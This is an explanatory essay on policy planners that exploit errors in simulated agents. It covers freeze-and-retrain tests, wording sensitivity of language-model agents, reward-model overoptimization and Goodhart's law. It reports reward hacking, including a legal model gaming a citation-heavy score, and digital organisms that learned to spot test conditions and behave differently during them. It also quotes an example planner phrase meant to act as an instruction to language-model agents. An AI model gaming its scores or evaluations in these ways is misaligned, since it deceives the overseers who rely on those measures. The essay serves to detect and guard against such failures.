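Economists often simplify a model by replacing its curves with straight lines. Kim and Kim, in *Spurious Welfare Reversals in International Business Cycle Models*, show that the resulting errors can reverse a welfare ranking, so that people seem better off when they have fewer ways to insure against bad years. *Inaccuracy of Loglinear Approximation in Welfare Calculations* finds that, for some parameter values, risk sharing between two countries produces a gain of 4 per cent in the accurate solution but a loss of 16 per cent in the straight-line version, so a planner using the straight-line version would wrongly reject risk sharing.

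### Agents that have not finished adapting

When the AI Economist's planner began optimizing too early, welfare failed to rise, so the researchers noticed the problem. It is harder to spot when slow learning makes a rule look better than it is. This can happen because the planner's scores always come from agents that learned under slightly earlier taxes.

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* that a designer can profit from such a lag. In their example, an employer gains 1 whenever a project succeeds and pays the worker a share of it. The worker can make no effort and always fail, make a medium effort at a cost of 1/6 and succeed half the time, or make a high effort at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed. The employer earns 1/3 per step with the best fixed share.

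The worker learns by adding up what each level of effort would have paid so far and choosing the highest total. The employer can exploit this by paying slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the run and nothing afterwards. Halfway through a run of T steps, medium and high effort both have totals of about T/12. Once the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per step and medium effort only 1/6. The total for medium effort therefore stays above zero until the end, and the worker continues at medium effort, unpaid, for the whole second half. The employer averages 5/12 per step, 25 per cent more than the best fixed share would earn.

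This works only if the employer knows roughly when the run will end, and even mild uncertainty greatly reduces the advantage. It also fails against a more sophisticated learner that compares the results of each action it has taken with what other actions would have achieved on the same occasions.

Some lag is realistic. Guruganesh and colleagues argue that people often learn from experience in roughly this way, and a taxpayer may take years to notice that a tax credit has ended. But the lag in a simulation depends on training settings, such as the learning rate, that nobody chose to match taxpayers' behavior. An analyst who wants a realistic lag should build it into the agent model and calibrate it.

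### Agents that solve the wrong problem

In *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, Chen and Zhang (2025) trained a simulated firm in a labour market whose equilibrium they could calculate. The firm decides how many vacancies to post. Wages rise with market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. In theory, competition brings tightness to 0.78 and the firm earns about 0.168 per period. The trained firm settled at a tightness of about 0.1 and earned considerably more.

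Chen and Zhang attribute the difference to two errors. The first is *structural bias*. The simulator contained one firm and treated its vacancies as the whole market's, so the firm learned to hold wages down by posting fewer vacancies, which one firm among thousands could not do.

The other is *parametric bias*, in which costs or discounting mean different things in the learning program and the economic model. By their calculation, the firm underestimated the long-run cost of hiring by a factor of 1 + r/λ, or about 1.7, where r is the quarterly interest rate (0.01) and λ is the share of jobs that end each quarter (0.0144).

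The researchers corrected the structural bias by holding tightness fixed while the firm learned, then updating tightness to match the firm's behaviour, and repeating the process. They corrected the parametric bias by multiplying the cost of a vacancy by 1.7. Tightness settled near 0.78 with both corrections, but was too high with only the first and far too low with only the second.

Their account of the parametric bias is open to question. The learning program discounted the future by a factor of 0.99 per quarter, almost exactly what an interest rate of 1 per cent implies. A firm that maximized this discounted profit perfectly would already account for interest. The trained firm may have hired too much because its learning was only approximate, in which case the correction adds a second artifact to offset the first.

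The firm is an agent, but a planner could still exploit its behaviour. In standard theory, a minimum wage can raise employment where a single employer holds wages down, but tends to lower it in a competitive market. A planner working with the uncorrected firm might recommend a minimum wage to fix a problem that exists only in the simulator. But real employers often have some power over wages, so the competitive equilibrium isn't automatically the right target either.

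### Evidence from economic simulators

There are few published cases of a planner exploiting an artifact in an economic simulator, and none is as clear as the falling creatures. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the experiments are hard to rerun. In *EconoJax*, Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the AI Economist's four-agent results with the published code. After a week, the program had completed about 150 million of the required billion steps and the results had not fully converged. The program also often ran out of memory.

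Ponse and colleagues also built a faster version of the economy without the map. With 100 agents and three tax brackets, their planner usually learned rates that rise with income, but in some runs the rates fell or formed an M shape. The original study's planner had learned a mixture of rising and falling rates. The two economies differ in too many ways to attribute the disagreement to any one artifact, and Ponse and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on choices made in the simulation. Training takes about 13 minutes in their version, so an analyst could retrain the agents 20 times in under five hours.

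### The freeze-and-retrain test

The test below looks for gains that come from artifacts. The analyst runs it on both the new rule and the status quo rule.

1. Freeze the rule. If a neural network sets new rates each year, freeze the network.
2. Retrain the agents from scratch with several new random seeds. Agents kept from the search may still have habits they learned under earlier rules.
3. Check whether any agent can gain by deviating. Hold everyone else's behaviour fixed and train one new agent of each type to do as well as it can. If it gains more than a small tolerance, continue training the whole population. Repeat the check with a different learning algorithm, since one algorithm may miss a better response that another finds.
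4. Change the mechanics one at a time, retraining the agents after each change:
   - Double the length of the run, or let it end at a random time.
   - Halve the time step and rescale everything defined per step. In the AI Economist, a year would then have 200 steps instead of 100 and the discount factor would rise from 0.998 to about 0.999.
   - Tighten the numerical tolerances, widen any caps and count how many agents reach them.
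   - Randomize skills, savings and starting places, and leave the first few years out of the score.
   - Change the number of agents. The firm with structural bias could pass every other check, because it had learned the best response to a badly built market.
5. Compare the gains. If the gain falls from 3 per cent to 2 per cent when the step is halved, and the error is proportional to the step, the gain with very short steps would be about 1 per cent.

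Tax years exist in reality, so the simulation should keep them, and modelers should check the amount of shifting between years against data. The end of a run usually corresponds to nothing real, so moving it should make little difference to the average gain per year.

The planner must not train on these variations, or it may learn to pass the test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to remove digital organisms that had evolved to copy themselves faster. He measured their speed in a separate test environment that always supplied the same inputs. The organisms evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying themselves during the test.

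### An invented example: the refundable surcharge

Suppose a planner maximizes net revenue per worker over a ten-year run, ignoring interest. It proposes a compulsory surcharge of 100 a year, and the state refunds each payment three years later as 110. The state collects 1,000 over the run but pays only seven refunds, worth 770, so the surcharge appears to raise 230 more than the status quo.

The analyst freezes the rule and retrains the agents. They now work slightly less, which costs the state 5 per worker each year and reduces the gain to 180. No agent can do better by deviating, so the rule passes the first three steps. The analyst then changes the length of the run.

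| Test | Gain over the status quo, per worker |
|---|---|
| Original search, 10 years | 230 |
| Agents retrained, 10 years | 180 |
| Agents retrained, 20 years | 30 |
| Agents retrained, 40 years | −270 |

For a run of N years, the gain after retraining is 330 − 15N. The 330 is the three refunds that the state still owes when the run ends, and the 15 is the real annual cost, with 10 in extra refunds and 5 in lost revenue. The rule loses money every year, but the score shows a gain for any run shorter than 22 years. If the planner's score had counted unpaid refunds as a debt, the ten-year run would have shown a loss of 150.

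## Checking rules optimized against language-model agents

The freeze-and-retrain test changes the mechanics of a simulation, but agents played by language models need further checks because they read the rule as text. A simulated taxpayer trained by reinforcement learning receives its tax rate as a number, whereas a language model receives a sentence and may react to the wording as well as the amount. If it does, a planner can gain from wording that would make no difference to real taxpayers.

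### The LLM Economist

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated a tax system with 100 workers, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for every worker. Each worker's prompt contains a short persona, such as a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more or a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The researchers drew the workers' skills, which determine their hourly pay, from a distribution fitted to a 2023 US census survey. Workers repeatedly choose how many hours a week to work, from 0 to 100, and the state shares its revenue equally among them.

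The planner is also a language model. Once per simulated tax year, it can move the rate in each of seven income brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The model's weights stay fixed, so the planner and workers learn only from the past results in their prompts. Simulated welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income before tax, so poorer workers count for more.

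The length of the tax year matters because workers need time to adapt before the planner moves again.

| Steps per tax year | Welfare reached, as a share of the estimated optimum |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

After a tax change, the workers' utility settled within about 120 steps. The planner had roughly 40 tax years in the tests with the shortest years and only about 23 in the test with the longest, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the low scores.

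The planner's final schedule raised welfare 93 per cent above its level under the US federal schedule, and a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The researchers found the Saez schedule by trying a grid of changes around the planner's schedule and keeping the best. They did not use Saez's formula because they could not estimate a single elasticity for seven brackets. Both figures are therefore the best scores from searches on the same simulated workers, so the optimizer's curse applies to both.

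Karten and colleagues also swapped the underlying model. Llama reached 90.0 per cent of maximum welfare, GPT-3.5 Turbo 97.8 per cent and GPT-4o 98.2 per cent. This suggests that stronger models optimize better inside the simulation. It doesn't show whether a schedule found with Llama workers would also do well with GPT-4o workers, a comparison that could expose exploitation. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) report a similar check in *TaxAgent*, which uses a tax planner and 50 simulated households. Their planner still beat the US and Saez taxes when they changed the planner's model, but a test for exploitation should change the households' model, because the planner exploits errors in the households.

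### The satisfaction flag

In the seven-bracket version, the language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax. A worker's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ·l^δ − (1 − s)·φ

where C is income after tax and rebate, l is hours worked, and η, ψ and δ are fixed numbers. The flag s is 1 if the worker is satisfied and 0 if not, so a dissatisfied worker loses the fixed amount φ. The penalty is large: a tax that is one bracket away from what the persona wants halves the worker's utility.

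The paper prints the reasoning of one simulated worker, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000. The entrepreneur is satisfied because it keeps 68 per cent of its next dollar, above its target of 65 per cent, and pays about 22 per cent in tax overall, below its limit of 25 per cent.

The paper does not show that its planner exploited the flag, so the rest of this argument analyses the design. Suppose a worker with the same target has a utility of 100 when satisfied, φ is 50, and the worker's marginal rate is 36 per cent. The worker keeps 64 per cent of its next dollar, so it is dissatisfied and its utility is 50. Cutting the rate to 34 per cent might add 1 to its utility through higher take-home pay, but it adds 50 through the flag. A planner can therefore raise welfare a great deal by learning each persona's threshold and setting its rate just low enough to satisfy it.

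The flag alone could produce a gain as large as the one reported. If every worker were dissatisfied under the US schedule and satisfied under the new one, welfare would roughly double with no change in anyone's hours or income. The paper doesn't break down the 93 per cent gain. It describes a representative worker whose utility started about 30,000 below the level without the penalty and ended almost equal to it, and presents this as a success of the planner.

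Real people care whether a tax seems fair, so some penalty may be reasonable, but nobody measured these thresholds or the size of φ. A wrong threshold is an error in the agent model and can lead to exploitation, while a wrong φ is an error in the welfare measure and can lead to reward hacking. An analyst can check for both by reporting welfare with and without the penalty, then moving each rate up and down by a point or two. If a gain depends on the thresholds, it will drop suddenly when a rate moves in one direction.

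### How simulated people differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people, all playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same automated service agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0 per cent of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. Only 1.0 per cent of its turns were short, compared with 29.0 per cent for people, and it expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did.

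Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier than people did. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, who volunteered information and rarely pushed back. Taxpayers simulated by such models might read every notice and answer every question fully, which would make any rule that relies on cooperation look more effective than it is.

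More capable models do not necessarily simulate people more realistically. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest simulators on this benchmark, probably because their training made them so agreeable. Better instructions may not help either. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one simulator with a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

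Language models also differ from people in their economic choices. People usually weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated this ratio at between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a ratio of about 1 for Qwen3 reasoning models, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that some models weigh gains more heavily than losses. If a planner compares a fine of 50 for filing taxes late with a bonus of 50 for filing on time, simulated taxpayers with a ratio of 1 will respond equally to both, while real taxpayers would probably respond more to the fine.

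Models and people differ even more in patience. In the usual formula, a person values 100 paid after D days as much as 100/(1 + kD) paid now. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire for estimating k. For a Gemini model, a Claude model and Qwen3-8B, k was 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, a payment of 100 due in 90 days is worth about 87 now to the models and 46 to people, so a planner relying on these models would overestimate how much people value a delayed savings bonus. Yet a review of earlier work, Wang, Wu and colleagues' *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), reports that models discount the future more heavily than people do. An analyst therefore can't assume the direction of the error and has to measure it for the model in use.

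In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees each to 20 of the 100 language-model agents in a simulated town. About 13 simulated days later, those 20 agents had spent only 3 to 4 per cent of the money, whereas estimates for real households range from 20 to 50 per cent. Those estimates usually cover months, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a planner using these agents would still see little benefit in a cash payment meant to raise demand.

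Simulated people also vary too little. Suppose real entrepreneurs become dissatisfied at marginal tax rates ranging from 25 to 45 per cent. A cut from 36 to 34 per cent then satisfies only a few more of them, but it satisfies every simulated entrepreneur at once if a single model gives them all a limit of 35 per cent.

A model can predict how people behave and still fail to reproduce that behavior when it simulates them. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 social experiments with known human results. On a measure of how often the direction of an effect is right, the best model scored 0.847 when it predicted the effect and 0.453 when simulated participants acted out the experiment.

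They also prove that a simulation can match every individual's behaviour and still reverse the effect of a rule. Suppose two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. One always repeats their first choice. Without disclosure, the other does too, and they match half the time. A new rule discloses the first choice of the person who always repeats to the other person before they choose again. If real people copy the choice they see and simulated people do the opposite, disclosure raises success from 50 to 100 per cent in reality and cuts it to zero in the simulation. Each person chooses each option half the time in both cases, so checking each person's choices separately would not reveal the error.

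### Sensitivity to wording and to the choice of model

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how much the format of a persona affects an agent's behaviour. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When they rewrote a persona from a plain format into a descriptive one, cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent. Against simple fixed opponents, the same change shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so interaction between the agents made the effect much larger.

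Persona format had an effect of up to 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but at most 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in different terms shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and presenting the history of play differently shifted it by up to 6.2.

The choice of model can matter as much as the rule. When *Artificial Institutions* (2026) changed only the rules of exchange and held simulated traders' values and costs fixed, outcomes changed about as much as they do between very different model families. Regmi and colleagues replaced a Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in the simulated town, and median wealth fell by 22.9 per cent. As a control, they moved the agents to a different arrangement of the same town, which had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality. That makes it much more likely that the change of model caused the fall.

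### Do gains in simulation carry over to real people?

The best evidence from 2026 concerns AI assistants, not public policy. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to choose between the assistants' replies while working on a piece of writing.

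| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | Win rate against the untrained assistant, with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in that simulator by 20 points, but people chose its replies no more often than the untrained assistant's (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). The two trained assistants also scored almost equally in the role-playing simulator, although people preferred the one trained with real messages 57.3 per cent of the time. A larger role-playing model did not produce significantly better assistants.

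The large simulated gain disappeared, but the assistant did not become worse than before. The evidence of harm comes from tests with other simulators. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), training with an unadjusted simulator cut an assistant's score for editing documents from 32.2 to 26.1, although its accuracy in mathematics rose from 82.3 to 89.3 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to simulated users that accept bad edits. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained a service agent with a simulated user whose replies varied little. The agent's score with that user stayed high, while its score with a user played by GPT-4.1 rose and then fell. Making the simulated user's replies more random during training prevented this decline, much as added randomness helped in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment.

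These results transfer only partly to public policy. A tax schedule may have seven adjustable numbers, while an assistant has billions, so optimizing the schedule leaves much less room to fit a simulator's quirks. But taxpayers have money at stake and years to find loopholes, whereas the participants were writing blog posts and personal statements and had no reason to game the assistant.

The warning about errors in simulated people applies to public policy more readily than the remedy, which is to train them on records of real behaviour. Chat companies have millions of real messages to train on, and social platforms have similar records. *PolicySim* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users on data from X and Weibo, then uses them to optimize what a platform recommends. A finance ministry has tax returns, but these mostly describe behaviour under the current rule.

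### When the planner writes what the agents read

The danger grows if the planner also writes an announcement or explanation for the rule. A planner that controls only numbers has to find a schedule that agents respond to wrongly, but one that also writes text can keep the same schedule and try different phrases until the agents work more or say they are satisfied. Agreeable agents, like the simulated users that accepted bad edits, make this easier.

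In one version of the LLM Economist, workers elect the planner each year and candidates publish written platforms. In one printed example, the candidate proposes to flatten a middle tax bracket and raise the top rate slightly, reasoning that this will sound fair to the median voter. The platforms' text affects who wins and therefore which taxes apply. The paper doesn't test whether the same tax schedules would win if described neutrally.

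Real people also respond to wording, but not necessarily to the same wording. Many never read the announcement, and those who do may also hear critics describe it differently. The planner's text could even include a remark that works as an instruction to a language model, such as "reasonable citizens report being satisfied."

The simplest protection is not to show the agents any text written by the planner. A fixed program can instead describe each rule's schedule to them in the same plain format. If the wording is part of the rule, as in a public health campaign, only a trial with real readers can show whether it works.

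### Tests of wording, personas and model

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends checking whether results hold when prompts, personas, starting conditions and model settings change. For an optimized rule, the analyst checks whether its gain over the status quo rule holds. As in the freeze-and-retrain test, the analyst tests both rules under each change, lets the agents adapt again and keeps the altered simulations hidden from the planner.

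1. Add irrelevant wording as a control. Change the tax office's address or the order of two unrelated paragraphs, and repeat this perhaps ten times. The spread of the results shows how much the gain varies for no good reason.
2. Paraphrase the rule. Someone other than the planner should write several versions and check that each one describes exactly the same tax.
3. Restate equal amounts. A tax of 34 per cent is the same as keeping 66 cents of each extra dollar, and 1,200 a year is the same as 100 a month. Some real people react to such differences, so compare any change with the size of the effect in human studies.
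4. Change the personas. Rewrite them in another format, draw a new population and remove any stated opinions about tax.
5. Change the model family that plays the agents, then repeat the wording tests. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that sensitivity to such choices itself differs greatly between models.

In an invented example, a planner cuts a middle tax rate from 36 to 34 per cent and reports a welfare gain of 6 per cent.

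| Version of the simulation | Gain over the status quo |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 6.0% |
| Irrelevant wording added | 5.6% to 6.3% |
| Rule paraphrased | 5.2% to 6.5% |
| Rates stated as the share workers keep | 1.1% |
| Opinions about tax removed from personas | 0.9% |
| Workers played by another model family | 0.7% |

Changing irrelevant wording moves the gain by less than half a percentage point, so the fall to about 1 per cent is not noise. Most of the gain seems to come from how one model compares a stated tax rate with a persona's opinions. If changes in irrelevant wording had produced gains anywhere from −2 to 9 per cent, the simulation would have been too unstable to measure a gain of 6 per cent.

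These tests can't expose a quirk that all the models share. The Gemini, Claude and Qwen models in the questionnaire study were all far more patient than people, so a late savings bonus could look equally good whichever one was used. Before the search begins, the analyst should therefore give the agents tasks with known human results, such as gambles with possible losses, choices between early and late payments, and an unexpected sum of money to spend or save.

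## Deciding how far to optimize

The checks so far apply to a finished rule. A designer can also limit the search for one, because a planner may find real improvements in early rounds and mostly exploit errors in the simulation in later ones. The best measurements of this pattern come from language models, which are relevant because any case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking.

### How true quality rises and falls

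To make a language model more helpful, developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. At first the answers improve, but with more training their true quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is called *overoptimization*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimization pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score.

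Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's answers changed from light to heavy optimization. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized answers against one of these, and checked the results with the large model. One of their methods was *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model writes n answers and the one that the small reward model scores highest is kept. A planner that tries n random tax schedules and keeps the top scorer searches in the same way.

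They measured search effort by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimized model gives. For best-of-n selection, they used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. To derive it, rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank, but the best of n has rank u with probability density n·u^(n−1). The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) is then log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound, and that it is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice. If a planner draws 1,000 times from a menu of five equally likely rules, the formula gives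 5.9, but the true figure cannot exceed log 5, or about 1.6.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true gain over the original model closely followed

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1.

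| Answers tried (n) | Distance (d) | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10^43 | 10 | 0 |

The gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero by d = 10. With these values, no realistic best-of-n search would reach the peak, and 1,000 tries produce almost three-quarters of the largest possible gain. Stopping well before the peak therefore gives up fairly little of the gain. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each training step starts where the last one ended.

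*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for this kind of curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. But optimizing a wrong score doesn't always make true quality fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n selection true quality has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized wrong rewards in many small artificial environments, and the true reward fell from a peak in 19.3 per cent of the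 experiments.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved the true score, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence, the largest achievable true gain is roughly proportional to

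√(the smaller of log M and K)

The argument treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m). M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so no search can gain more than the best of 2M draws would. Once K exceeds log M, there is no more information to guide the search, and searching further risks overoptimization.

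To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for √M. The experiment therefore doesn't settle the exact form, though √M fits much less well than the other two. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

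For best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so the useful number of tries, n, grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. For a tax, the nearest equivalent to such a comparison is one between two schedules whose real effects are known, and a finance ministry may have very few of these. A simulator can do better than this suggests only if its economic theory is right, because it relies on that theory to generalize from one schedule to another.

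### A recent case

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions using a hand-written score. The score rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. In the second half of training, the score averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

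Accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. It often wrote legal prose until it hit its limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), before reaching the line where it was supposed to answer. A larger limit might have prevented much of the drop.

The true reward stayed flat instead of peaking, and it gave little warning of how much the model had changed. On the test questions, the original model got 50 per cent right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. The trained model got 7.2 per cent right and 3.7 per cent wrong, for an average of about 0.035. The average dipped only slightly, while the share of questions answered fell from 90 to 11 per cent. For the same reason, a tax designer should track revenue, hours worked and the incomes of the poorest separately, as well as total welfare.

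### Why the largest errors matter most

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. The popular version, *Goodhart's law*, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. How badly the measure fails depends on the *tail* of its errors, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose a rule's score is its real gain plus an unrelated error. If both are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score usually reflects some real gain as well, so further search keeps helping, though less and less. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large one falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed errors, a very high score usually comes from a huge error and is weak evidence of real gain.

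In an invented example, the real gains of possible tax schedules have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. One simulator makes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 points on every schedule. Another scores 999 schedules in 1,000 perfectly, but a bug adds between 20 and 500 points to the remaining one. (These errors have an upper limit, so they aren't strictly heavy-tailed, but they have much the same effect.)

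| Schedules tried | Average real gain of the winner, normal errors | Average real gain of the winner, rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | about 0 |

The simulator with the bug is better for short searches but useless for long ones. Checking 100 random schedules would miss the bug nine times in ten. TaxAI's results with 1,000 households showed that huge errors occur in economic simulators.

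El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when real value lies between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, stricter selection raises real value only up to a plateau. When errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, stricter selection first raises real value and then lowers it back to the average of unselected options. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, add that with heavy-tailed errors a language model can reach a very high score with hardly any KL divergence from the original model, so a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

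El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case much closer to public policy, in which a program recommends content to a user. One adjustable number controls how strongly the program reacts to feedback. The measure used to choose that number underestimates how quickly the content changes the user's tastes. Over a wide range of settings, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest measured satisfaction (61,099) had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

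Most of these proofs assume that errors are unrelated to real value, which is doubtful for public policy. For example, the alternating tax scored well because of the same feature that made it bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If real values and errors are both normally distributed and real values vary more than errors, further optimization still helps. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany low real values, and optimization drives real value to its minimum.

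### Plotting the curve for a public rule

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. A designer can still look for it during the search, but the methods for doing so come from work on language models and small test problems, so applying them to taxes is an extrapolation. In tax design, a *held-out simulator*, which the planner never optimizes against, takes the role of the large reward model.

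1. Before the search, choose several budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 schedules. Save the planner's best schedule at each budget. For reinforcement learning, save it after set numbers of training steps.
2. Run each saved schedule and the status quo rule in the held-out simulator, and let the agents there adapt to both.
3. Plot the gain in each simulator against the number of schedules tried, on a logarithmic scale. To compare different search methods, plot the held-out gain against the planner's own score instead. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, but that the two looked more alike on this kind of plot.
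4. Repeat the whole search with new random seeds to see how much the curves vary.
5. Choose the smallest budget whose held-out gain is within that variation of the highest.

In this invented example, gains are percentages of welfare and repeated searches differ by about 0.2 points.

| Schedules tried | Gain in the planner's simulator | Gain in the held-out simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
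| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.9 | −0.4 |

The designer should stop at 1,000 schedules, because the extra 0.1 points at 10,000 could easily be noise. The problem doesn't show up in the planner's own score. The optimizer's curse also applies to the 1.8, because the designer used the held-out scores to choose the budget.

If the planner only tries random schedules, a single sample of them can be used to estimate when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues do this for language models, using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The designer of a tax could score a few hundred random schedules in both simulators and rank them by the planner's score. An average of their held-out gains, with each schedule weighted in proportion to u^(n−1), where u is its rank from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), estimates the result of a search of size n. The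 estimate is unreliable for searches larger than the sample, and a few hundred schedules would probably miss a bug that affects one schedule in 1,000.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true scores. The designer states how far the written reward could differ from the true one, and the search stops when the gain in score per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold based on that figure. In their experiments, this prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The proof assumes that only the reward is wrong. A faulty simulator also miscalculates how behaviour changes, so the guarantee doesn't apply to one.

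### Where the comparison with language models fails

A simulator's errors in predicting how people will respond to a policy are harder to detect and correct than a reward model's errors in judging outputs. If a reward model overrates a padded answer, anyone who reads the answer can notice the padding, and developers can ask people to judge the new answers and then retrain the model. But a tax schedule alone doesn't show how people will respond to it, and getting new evidence requires real people to live under the tax.

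The held-out simulator may lack the same response, in which case both curves will rise together. A continued rise in held-out welfare is therefore only weak evidence that the rule is improving, but a fall is a good reason to stop.

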